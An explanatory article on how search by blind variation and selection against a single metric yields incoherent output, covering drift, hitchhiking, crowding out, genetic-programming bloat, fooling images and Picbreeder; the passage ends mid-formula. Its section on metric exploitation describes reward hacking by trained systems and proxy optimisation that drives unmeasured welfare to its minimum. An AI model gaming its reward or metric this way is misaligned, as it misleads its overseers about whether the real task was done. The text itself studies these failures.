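# Why blind variation and selection by a metric can produce incoherent outputs

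## What blind variation, selection by a metric and incoherence mean

Blind variation and selective retention is a form of search by trial and error. A process generates variants without information about which will succeed, a test selects the successful ones, and the next round builds on those. Biological evolution works this way, and engineers have written computer programs that imitate it. In many of these programs the test is a single number, or metric, such as a fitness score or a reward. For a website, the metric may be a count of views. Searches of this kind have solved hard practical problems, but they have also produced programs padded with instructions that do nothing, images that no person can recognise, and articles and videos that drew an audience while offering it very little.

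The search method is an obvious possible cause of incoherent output, but some searches with very narrow metrics produce sensible results throughout, and some apparent nonsense turns out to be useful or to have an ordinary technical cause. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the search does at each step and exactly what is wrong with the output.

### The loop

An evolutionary algorithm applies blind variation and selection by a metric almost literally. It holds a population of candidate solutions, often strings of numbers or short programs. In each generation it copies some of them, alters the copies at random or splices two together, scores the results with a fitness function, and builds most of the next generation from the high scorers.

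Reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, follows the same steps. A game-playing agent or a language model tries actions with some randomness, a reward function scores them, and an update rule adjusts the system's parameters so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely. Training preserves these changes in probability rather than selecting which individuals survive.

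In click-driven publishing, people do much of the varying and selecting. A publisher puts out many headlines, articles or videos, looks at the views or the advertising income, and makes more of whatever did well. The platform's recommendation system also does some of the selecting by showing more people the items that earlier viewers clicked on.

Much of the loop's power comes from repetition, which helps only when the metric gives partial credit. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, the educational psychologist Gary Cziko contrasts two problems. A thief with a stolen bank card faces 10,000 possible codes, and a wrong guess rules out only that code. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser learns from each harvest whether to use more or less, so small gains can accumulate. Partial credit also makes a badly chosen metric dangerous, because the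 loop will accumulate small improvements in the wrong thing for as long as it runs.

### Campbell and the dispute over blindness

The phrase "blind variation" comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who published "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" in 1960. In a passage that Cziko quotes, Campbell called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". He argued that anyone who goes beyond what is already known has, by definition, no knowledge to guide them, and so must search blindly. Campbell thought the process needed a source of variation, a consistent criterion for selection, and a way to preserve what was selected.

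An obvious objection is that people use rules of thumb instead of varying blindly, as did the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that Herbert Simon helped to create. Campbell's answer, reproduced in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, is that a good rule of thumb represents "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort". It narrows the search but cannot explain the new part of the solution, and where it is only partly true, it rules out some unusual solutions.

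The psychologist Liane Gabora thinks this concedes too little. In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, Gabora (2011) criticizes the modern version of the theory, whose main defender is Dean Keith Simonton. She argues that creative people produce a few ideas intelligently rather than many blindly. If knowledge and association already steer the ideas towards what will work, then the steering explains the result and selection explains little of it. Her test case is the series of 45 sketches that Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. She argues that each sketch changed his sense of what the next one should achieve. No two sketches therefore faced the same test, so it is hard to say that one was selected over the other.

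Much of the disagreement is about the word "blind". In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009) distinguishes random, undirected and unjustified variation. Random variation, in her sense, makes every variant equally likely. Undirected variation, which is what biologists mean, can favour some variants over others, but never because they would be useful. Ultraviolet light, for example, raises the mutation rate but does not favour mutations for being helpful. Unjustified variation requires only that nobody knows beforehand whether the variant is any good. An engineer's educated guess is unjustified in this sense, but it is directed. Kronfeldner concludes that both sides accept the same facts about how people think and disagree over whether to describe them in Darwin's vocabulary.

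In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits that he was wrong to equate "blind" with "random" and to call the theory Darwinian, neither of which Campbell had done. A search can be blind without being random, as when a search party sweeps a field strip by strip without knowing which strip holds what it is looking for. Simonton now defines blindness as a matter of degree, using a number *v* from 0 to 1 for how much the creator knows in advance about a variant's usefulness. Ignorance is 0, an educated guess is about 0.5 and full expertise is 1, so a variant is blinder the closer *v* is to 0. When James Watson tried to fit together the bases inside the DNA molecule, he knew that one of four available combinations had to work, so *v* was about 0.25 for each.

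Two more numbers complete the scheme: *p*, the initial probability that the creator comes up with the variant, and *u*, how useful it finally proves. Creativity is then

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

and "sightedness", the opposite of blindness in a broader sense, is *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, so it is guided and blind at once. This disposes of the all-or-nothing version of the dispute. It does less for the charge of emptiness. In *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2014), Gabora had remarked that of course a creator does not know at the outset exactly how the task will go, and a theory built on that observation has little to offer. Simonton's formula makes creative ideas blind by definition, since (1 − *v*) is one of its factors. He grants that this can look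 like a tautology and points to signs that one could check in notebooks and drafts, such as a large number of useless attempts and a quality that does not climb steadily from one attempt to the next.

The scale is the useful part of this for metric-driven search, but it needs one amendment. Simonton's *v* measures knowledge of whether a variant will pass the test, and a process that generates variants can lack that knowledge while drawing on a great deal of knowledge about something else. A language model that attempts a hard mathematics problem may be poor at predicting whether its answer is right, but it will almost always produce grammatical sentences because it was trained on human writing. A program that flips random characters uses neither kind of knowledge. Whether outputs stay coherent depends less on how blind the variation is to the metric than on how blind it is to coherence, and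 variation can be completely blind to one and not at all blind to the other.

### Three kinds of incoherence

"Incoherent" covers several complaints, each of which calls for different evidence.

Some outputs are unreadable, meaning that people cannot make out what the text says or what the image shows. Testing this requires asking people, and the answer depends on who they are and what they know. An output that people cannot read may still carry information that a machine uses.

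Other outputs contain parts that do nothing. A program may run correctly and still include fifty instructions that never affect the result. Such parts can be found by removing them and checking whether anything changes. Whether a part has a function is separate from whether it is readable. Compiled software is unreadable to nearly everyone although most of it does necessary work, and a clear essay can contain three paragraphs of padding.

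In other outputs, every piece is legible and the pieces fit together, but the whole serves no purpose beyond the score. Studies of Soviet industry described factories that had to meet production targets by weight and so turned to their heaviest products, such as the largest nails. When the target was the number of items, they made the smallest, though the nails themselves were not defective in either case. Pointlessness is the hardest complaint to establish, because it depends on a judgement about what the output was for, and an outsider may have missed a use for it.

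### Four ways to get there

**Neutral drift** is random change in a property that the metric does not test. Take a meaningful sentence of 100 letters, counting spaces, and a metric that tests the same 20 of them in every generation. Those 20 stay correct, because any copy that gets one wrong loses. Each of the other 80 has a probability of 0.01 per generation of a redraw at random from 27 symbols, the alphabet and the space. After 200 generations the chance that an untested letter is still the original one is

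1/27 + (26/27) × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17

The factor 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.13, is the chance that the letter was never redrawn. The rest of the formula accounts for letters that were redrawn but happen to match the original. On average, about 13 of the 80 letters match the original.

The metric doesn't measure any of this, so the sentence has a perfect score at both the start and the end. Words are also corrupted faster than letters. After 50 generations, about 62% of the untested letters are still right, but a five-letter word made up of them has about a 9% chance of being intact. After 200 generations, that chance is roughly one in 8,000. A larger population or stronger selection doesn't help, because each untested letter in a surviving sentence has still been copied 200 times along its line of descent, while selection acted only on other letters.

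**Hitchhiking** is the spread of a useless feature because it happened to occur alongside a successful one. Suppose one of the 20 tested letters starts out wrong, and a copy corrects it but garbles an untested letter in the same round. That copy wins, and all its descendants inherit both changes. Drift would scatter different errors through the population, whereas hitchhiking can quickly give every copy the same error, which an observer may mistake for a deliberate style. Hitchhiking can happen wherever a single score covers many features. For example, when a language model is rewarded for a correct final answer, the reward can also reinforce odd phrases in the text leading up to it.

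Drift and hitchhiking don't require a conflict between the score and the sense of the sentence, since readable copies would have scored just as well. **Crowding out** does involve a conflict, because a property disappears as a result of using resources that would raise the score if used elsewhere. If the metric counts how often the word "cheap" occurs in 100 letters, each repetition replaces five other letters, and the highest-scoring text is "cheap" repeated twenty times.

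Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They suppose that people care about *L* attributes of the world and that more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits them jointly, so raising one leaves less room for the others. A machine then maximizes a fixed proxy, their term for the metric, which rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. Their first result is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

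The paper acknowledges that this alone does not make the outcome bad, since the gains might be worth the losses. Its second theorem gives conditions under which they are not. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Then for any level of human welfare, however low, the search will end at or below it if some attribute missing from the metric has a low enough minimum. If the assumption about extremes does not hold, this harm is not guaranteed.

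The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (from clicks or watch-time), quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is their sum, the squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As an illustration with invented figures and a floor of zero, suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so the proxy is 2 and welfare is 16. As the system shifts effort towards the proxy, it reaches a point where all four attributes are 5, the proxy is 10 and welfare is 20. Anyone who checked then would find the metric working well. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy has then risen to about 14.1, but welfare has fallen to the same figure.

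Two assumptions limit where the theorem applies. The first is that every attribute uses up some of a limited resource. This is untrue of the 80 untested letters, where a correct letter takes up no more room than a wrong one, so they decay by drift, which the theorem doesn't cover. The second is that the search runs to the end, but many real searches stop early. The theorem does not, however, assume anything about how the machine searches, so a planner with perfect foresight would crowd out diversity as thoroughly as a blind one, and probably sooner.

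The same goes for **metric exploitation**, which means raising the score through errors or gaps in the metric. In crowding out, the metric may still accurately measure its own narrow quantity, such as clicks, whereas in exploitation the score no longer measures what it was supposed to. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors who were paid according to disadvantaged pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to questions from that test. Machine learning researchers call the equivalent behaviour in trained systems reward hacking.

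Campbell took a close interest in such cases and drew from them what people now call Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart had a similar thought about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version of his law, which holds that a pattern observed in statistics will "tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the law to overoptimization, the stage at which further pursuit of a metric is useless or harmful, and stress that it has several distinct causes.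 One cause, which requires no cheating, is that choosing the highest scores also means choosing the metric's largest errors. Neither law covers the decaying sentence very well, because its metric continues to measure 20 letters without error and puts no pressure on the other 80.

### What would keep the sentence readable

One remedy is a metric that tests readability. If the score depends on all 100 letters, copies with a wrong letter are not selected and the drift stops. But judging whether a sentence reads well usually takes a reader, and readers are slow and expensive. A cheaper substitute, such as the share of words that appear in a dictionary, is another narrow metric, and "the the the the" gets a perfect score on it.

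Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two related remedies for crowding out work within their model. The first is to require the machine to hold every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. With a suitably chosen proxy, any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but this requirement is hard to meet when nobody can list those attributes. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers what currently matters most to people. This guarantees improvement only while some attributes still matter more than others, and only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

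The other remedy keeps the metric but restricts the variation to readable sentences. Instead of redrawing letters, it might swap whole words for others that fit the grammar, and reject any swap that would change the 20 tested letters. Gabora finds this sort of guidance in human creators. Every generation would be readable, but after enough swaps the sentence would be about something else, or about nothing in particular, even though it was still good English with the 20 tested letters correct. Restricting the variation this way therefore prevents unreadable incoherence but still allows the orderly, pointless kind.

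## Evolved programs that fill with code that does nothing

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidate solutions are computer programs. In the early 1990s, its users noticed that their programs kept growing after they stopped improving, and that most of the extra code had no effect on the answer. Useless code is easier to identify than an unreadable image or a pointless video, and researchers have switched some of its suspected causes on and off.

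### How genetic programming works

The standard method stores each program as a tree. In the tree for x + 3 × y, the plus sign is the root. One of its branches ends in x, and the other leads to the multiplication sign, which branches to 3 and y. The user supplies a list of functions, such as + and ×, for the points where the tree forks, and a list of inputs and constants for the tips.

The system begins a run by assembling several hundred or a few thousand program trees at random from those lists. It runs each program on test cases whose answers the user already has, then counts the correct results or adds up the errors to get a fitness score. It chooses each of two parents by holding a tournament, in which it draws a handful of programs at random (say seven) and takes the fittest. Crossover then replaces a random branch of the first parent with a copy of a random branch from the second.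 Some systems add mutation, which replaces a random branch with a new random one. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a program passes every test or time runs out.

Crossover always produces a valid program, but it cuts at points unrelated to the code's purpose. The variation is therefore blind to the metric and almost blind to coherence. Evolved programs sometimes exploit flaws in their tests, but useless code grows even when the tests have no flaws.

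### Bloat and introns

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Some growth is necessary, since a small random program may be too simple to solve the problem. Introns, a word that programmers borrowed from genetics, are pieces of code whose removal leaves the result unchanged. Here is a small program that contains one:

x + (y − y) × (x + 3)

Since y − y is always zero, the program returns x. Its tree has nine nodes, counting each function and each tip, but a single node would do the same job. The branch x + 3 is completely inert, because the program would multiply any branch in its place by zero. But if crossover turned y − y into x − y, that branch would no longer always be zero, and x + 3 would begin to affect the answer. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) uses "intron" only for the completely inert kind of branch and calls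 branches like y − y "constants".

Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs for thousands of generations on the six-input multiplexer, a small logic problem. Two of the six binary inputs form an address that picks out one of the other four, and the program has to output the one picked. A perfect score is 64, one point for each possible combination of inputs. In a typical run, the useless code grew while the effective code barely changed. A perfect program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its output. One from generation 500 had 16,831 instructions, with 141 effective ones in much the same arrangement. By generation 4,000 the program trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet all the effective code in the population fitted into 721 positions around the root.

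### Why drift alone does not explain the growth

An early experiment counts against neutral drift as the explanation for why evolved programs grow, even though the fitness score does not test length. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reports the results from Walter Tackett's 1994 thesis. The average growth in size was proportional to the selection pressure, meaning how strongly the system favoured fitter programs, and there was no bloat when the system ignored fitness.

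Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee later derived an equation that shows why. It applies to symmetric crossover, in which the chance of choosing a particular pair of cutting points does not depend on which parent comes first. In its simplified form it reads

E[μ(*t* + 1)] = Σ *ℓ* × *p*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Here μ(*t* + 1) is the mean program size in the next generation and E stands for its expected value. The sum runs over every size *ℓ*, and *p*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size in generation *t*. Crossover does not appear in the equation, because on average it inserts as much code as it removes. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

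E[μ(*t* + 1) − μ(*t*)] = Σ *ℓ* × (*p*(*ℓ*, *t*) − Φ(*ℓ*, *t*))

where Φ(*ℓ*, *t*) is the share of the current population that has size *ℓ*. If the system picks parents without regard to fitness, *p* equals Φ for every size and the expected change is zero.

Suppose half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, so the mean is 20. If selection picks the longer ones 60% of the time, the expected mean in the next generation is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22. If programs kept growing by 10% a generation, they would be more than ten times as long after 25 generations.

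Drift can still make program size change at random. Langdon reports that without selection, average size appears to follow a random walk, and that a population that reaches very small trees tends to stay there. Two one-node parents, for example, can only produce a one-node child. Drift also explains why the contents of an intron are arbitrary, just as it explained the decay of the untested letters in the sentence. But sustained growth requires selection to favour longer programs, even though the fitness function doesn't include length.

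### Why selection favours longer programs

Tackett found hitchhiking in genetic programming, where crossover often copies a useless branch along with the useful one next to it. This explains how useless code can spread while programs are improving, but it explains Langdon's runs less well, because programs there kept growing after the whole population had reached a perfect score and there were no further improvements.

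*The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) helped to establish another explanation, which is that there are far more long programs than short ones. The four logical functions and six inputs of the multiplexer problem can form 144 different trees containing one function, 6,912 containing two and 414,720 containing three. Above a certain size, the share of programs with any particular behaviour is roughly constant, so the number with that behaviour grows with the total. Once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new versions of programs it already has, and most of those versions are long. However, the size equation implies that under symmetric crossover, the abundance of long programs can raise the average size only if selection also picks them more often than expected from their share of the population.

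The crossover bias theory, which Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007, may explain why evolved programs grow. Crossover doesn't change the mean program size, but it produces many very small programs and a few large ones. The very small programs can rarely solve anything of interest, so selection discards them, and the remaining parents are longer than average. Crossover then produces more very small programs, and the process repeats.

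The remaining explanation, protection, has the most direct experimental support. Most random changes to working code make it worse. In the nine-node program above, three nodes lie in the inert branch, so a random cut has a one-in-three chance of landing there and doing no harm. If a useless 93-node branch replaced x + 3, the program would have 99 nodes and the chance would be 94%. The longer program would score no better, but more of its children would survive.

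In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) tested this idea with simulated foragers. Each forager carried a program of up to 27 instructions for looking, moving and reproducing. There was no separate fitness function, so programs spread only if the foragers that carried them reproduced. In one setting, reproducing took nothing from the parent, and every forager died within its first turn. In the run Stevenson describes, that turn allowed only two instructions, so any later ones never ran. The two-instruction program "reproduce, move" dominated for 20,000 generations. Longer programs that executed the same two instructions then displaced it, although their extra code did nothing.

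In that run, each mutation struck one random place in the program. It was certain to hit working code in a program of two instructions, but had only about a 2-in-27 chance of doing so in a program of 27. Stevenson then changed the rule so that each instruction mutated independently. Extra code no longer lowered the risk to the first two instructions, and the long programs lost their advantage. Because only the mutation rule differed, the comparison shows that the advantage came from protection against mutation. The test was narrow, with a tiny programming language and no crossover. In settings where the foragers lived long enough to execute the surplus instructions, the wasted time was a handicap and the programs did not bloat.

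Langdon's figures suggest that crossover has a similar effect. In the 500 generations after a typical population first became uniformly perfect, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code beneath a constant. About 0.4% of those children lost fitness, compared with about 40% of the few children with changes elsewhere. In one run, 90% of the 6,695 children that lost fitness had a main parent (the one that supplies the root) smaller than the population average. Selection eliminated these children, and the average size rose slowly.

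The same data weaken a related idea called removal bias. Useless code tends to sit in small branches near the tips of the tree, so a crossover that removes a useless branch usually replaces it with a larger one without harming the child. Langdon found that harmful crossovers removed more code than they added, but this effect was much smaller than the difference in size between the parents.

Protection also implies that growth should eventually stall. In a large enough tree, crossover almost never hits working code, so selection has almost no damaged children to remove. Langdon suggests a rough limit equal to the population size times the size of the working core, which is 500 × 497, or 248,500 nodes, for the main experiment. For ten further runs of 100,000 generations with populations of 50, he expected a limit of about 25,000. Individual trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million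 nodes, but by the end the average size had fallen to 6% or less of the maximum, and the median across the runs was 42,507. Growth did not continue indefinitely, but the formula only roughly predicts where it stops.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a cap on size or depth. In a common version, the system discards a child that exceeds the cap and keeps a copy of a parent instead. Parents just below the cap have oversized children most often, so this rule copies them most often, and the population fills with programs close to the cap.

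Parsimony pressure makes length part of the score. Each program receives an adjusted fitness

*f*′ = *f* − *c* × *ℓ*

where *f* is the original fitness, *ℓ* is the program's size and *c* sets the price of each node. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, warn that the right value of *c* is hard to find and depends on the problem. The multiplexer shows why. With *c* = 0.001, a perfect program of 15,495 nodes scores about 48.5 and a perfect one of 111 nodes scores about 63.9, so the shorter one wins as intended. With *c* = 0.5, the 111-node program falls to 8.5. A program that simply outputs one of the four data inputs gets 40 of the 64 cases right and scores 39.5, so the search would settle for it.

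Poli and McPhee used their size equation to choose *c* automatically. In each generation they set it to the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size. This is the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against size, so subtracting *c* × *ℓ* from fitness removes the average advantage of longer programs. The mean size then stays close to its starting value, unless the user specifies a different target.

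The Tarpeian method gives a very low score to a random portion of the programs that are longer than average, without running them. This saves computing time but discards some good programs. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, Naik and Dabhi (2013) compared it with three other ways of controlling program growth on six curve-fitting problems. On a problem with five variables, it produced trees of about 14 nodes, while the best alternative produced about 29, with almost the same fitness. On a sixth-degree polynomial, its trees were again smaller, at 25 to 28 nodes against 35 to 41. But its mean fitness was only 0.02 to 0.04, against 0.08 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Some of that gap may come from the artificially low scores the method assigns.

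Deleting introns as they appear is the most obvious remedy, but it can backfire. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, report earlier observations that pruning introns in every generation significantly reduces performance. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that editing out redundant code can make a population settle too early on a mediocre solution. We would expect both problems if introns protect working code, because an intron would then improve the chances of a program's descendants even though it contributes nothing to the program itself.

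Ratle and Sebag's experiment suggests that the benefit depends on crossover. Their system keeps a table of probabilities for the rules that build programs, generates each new population from the table, and adjusts the table towards the best results. It therefore has no crossover and does not breed from individual programs. They used it to search for the law governing a spring and a damper under a constant force. Average program size stayed almost constant, whereas in standard genetic programming it eventually rose exponentially. The better version of the system found the correct law in 5 of 20 runs, so introns were not essential to finding it. But the system also limited the depth of its programs and differed from the standard method in many other ways, so the result does not show that removing crossover was enough to stop programs growing.

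A less risky approach is to let the programs bloat and simplify them afterwards. Banzhaf and Bakurov record what every branch of a tree outputs on the training data, then replace large branches with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. On five benchmark datasets, this uncovered much smaller working programs inside the evolved trees. The replacements are guaranteed to match the originals only on the training data and could give different outputs on new inputs. Simplifying at the end also doesn't reduce the memory and computing time that the bloated population used during evolution.

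### Programs evolved by language models

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but has language models propose the changes to each program. These models have learned from code that people wrote, so their changes are much more likely than random ones to keep a program coherent. They also don't cut programs at random points, so padding should offer less protection.

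Programs in such systems still grow. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) measured the code that older OpenAI models wrote in evolutionary searches on three tasks. In searches with a system called LLaMEA, programs consistently became longer. More complex code tended to score better on the tasks of designing a general-purpose optimiser and a rule for packing bins, so the growth there may have been worthwhile. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler code tended to score better, yet the code still grew during the search. In one of the two systems used on this problem, no feature of the code was strongly related to its score. This growth comes close to the definition of bloat, although correlations cannot show which lines were useless.

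*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four newer systems, including OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. On mathematical tasks, the best program was a median of 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, the length hardly changed. Langdon's trees, by comparison, grew more than a hundredfold in 400 generations. These figures measure length, not dead code, and a program that is a third longer may simply do more.

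Much of the waste in these runs was repetition. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. Many other edits only adjusted numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with an ordinary optimiser, using 24 trials for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the full evolutionary run. The models also removed code at times, and in one run, deleting a program's entire final stage, along with some retuning, raised its score.

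*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) provides one suggestive example from AlphaEvolve. It used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. An early program from the run was simple, while the one from the end had complicated gating and regularization. On test data, the evolved programs improved on the starting program by less than the progress during the search had suggested. The extra code may have been bloat, or it may have overfitted the data used for scoring. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that bloat and overfitting are separate problems, and that fixing one need not fix the other.

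Pelleriti and colleagues may have measured little growth partly because the lines of descent were short. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Langdon's programs had hundreds of generations to accumulate useless code, and a language-model system that built on its own output for that long might also accumulate more.

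## Images bred for a classifier's score and images bred by human choice

Incoherence is visible at once in a picture, whereas users of a bloated program may never notice the useless code because the program still gives the right answers. Researchers have bred pictures with the same kind of encoding using two different selectors, an image classifier and visitors to a website. People could not tell what most of the pictures bred by the classifier's choices showed, while the visitors' choices produced skulls, butterflies and cars.

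### Breeding for a classifier's score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives each class it was trained on a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 1. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used the confidence scores of two classifiers as fitness functions. LeNet sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. It was trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images, and misclassifies 0.94% of new digits. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, and its first guess is wrong 42.6% of the time.

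The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place for each class, held by that class's current champion. At each step it picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the champion of any class for which it scores higher, so an image bred as a lizard can become the champion starfish. One run fills the whole archive, although the researchers got the same outcome when they evolved images for a single class at a time.

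They also compared two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding gives every pixel its own numbers, 784 in all for a digit and 196,608 for a colour picture. The search starts from random noise, and each mutation changes a tenth of the numbers at first and progressively fewer as the search goes on.

The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that computes a picture instead of storing it. For each pixel it takes in the coordinates *x* and *y* and returns a shade or a colour. Its nodes apply functions such as the sine, which repeats, and the Gaussian, which is symmetrical. Suppose one node computes

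e^(−(*wx*)²)

where *w* is a weight that mutation can change. With *w* = 1 the node returns 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so any pattern built on it alone has matching left and right halves. If a mutation raises *w* to 2, the value drops to 0.37 on both sides together. To do the same to a directly encoded image, mutation would have to alter thousands of pixels in step. Variation in a CPPN thus favours regular patterns, but it is as blind as the direct encoding to whether the pattern depicts anything.

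| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The last figure is as high as the classifier's confidence in real photographs. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives a median of 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet labels correctly. The direct encoding did much worse against AlexNet, but it still produced images that scored 99% or more for 45 classes.

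The directly encoded images look like television static, while the CPPN images consist of bold stripes, grids and curves. The two LeNet experiments used the same classifier and number of generations and reached the same median score, so the difference in appearance must come from the encoding. The directly encoded images were incoherent from the first generation, and removing the static would not have raised their score.

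The CPPN images usually contain some feature of the target class. The highest-scoring baseball image has red stitching on white, the starfish has orange on blue, and the remote control has an endless grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements by hand, the classifier's confidence in many images fell slightly. CPPNs tend to repeat patterns anyway, but here repetition also raised the score, which makes it a case of metric exploitation. A person who saw a remote control with ten times too many buttons would be less sure what it was.

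The researchers also produced high-scoring images without blind variation, using gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score. It too reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images, in a third visual style. When they added terms that penalised extreme pixel values, some objects became easier to make out and the average confidence was still 98.6%. Recognisable features therefore lowered the score only slightly, but maximising the score alone did not produce them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier learns the boundaries between classes and not what typical members look like.

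The researchers report no experiment with human viewers, so "unrecognisable" is their own judgement. They acknowledge that some images, including those labelled bagel, strawberry and digital clock, are recognisable once the viewer knows the label. Although the images had not been bred as art, the researchers entered a selection in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of submissions, and won an award.

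### Other classifiers and retraining

Some of these images get the same label from a second network, so they do not depend only on the quirks of the network they were bred against. Nguyen and colleagues bred CPPN images against one network and tested them on another with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Two such copies of AlexNet gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. For LeNet, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same top label to about 20% of the images, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

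The images therefore combine features that many networks respond to with errors specific to one network. Among the AlexNet images on which both copies agreed, the copy used in the breeding gave the higher confidence 96.6% of the time. Selecting for high scores also selected for errors, as Manheim and Garrabrant warn. Averaging several metrics reduces this effect but does not remove it. When the researchers scored images by the mean confidence of three networks of different designs, the median score after 4,000 generations was still 65.2%.

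They then tried to repair the metric by retraining the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. This failed on the digits. They bred new images against the retrained LeNet, added them to the extra class, retrained, and repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. By then the fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet the median confidence for newly bred images was 99.15%. The median had dropped as low as 72.5% in earlier rounds but recovered each time.

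On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence score from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining worked only when the researchers included about seven times as many fooling images as there were photographs in an ordinary class. They suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. A further test supports this. When they gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred, it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. Retraining had taught it to detect the encoding, so it rejected sensible CPPN pictures along with the nonsense.

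### Picbreeder

Those 70 pictures came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 CPPN images and chose one or more as parents. The site then produced 15 offspring using NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. After several rounds the visitor could publish a picture, and others could breed from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

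Most CPPNs draw meaningless blobs, yet Picbreeder users found thousands of interesting pictures, including an apple, a dolphin and a car. AlexNet's top label for a Picbreeder image was often related to its breeder's name for it. Nguyen and colleagues took this as proof that CPPNs could produce images that both people and classifiers recognise, even though their own search for high classifier scores had not led to such images.

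The best-known image bred by human choice is a skull, which took 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to produce a skull.

### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether Picbreeder's software could find its own pictures again if a score replaced the users. They took six published pictures as targets and ran NEAT 20 times on each, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations. The score compared grey levels at every pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels:

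*d* = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

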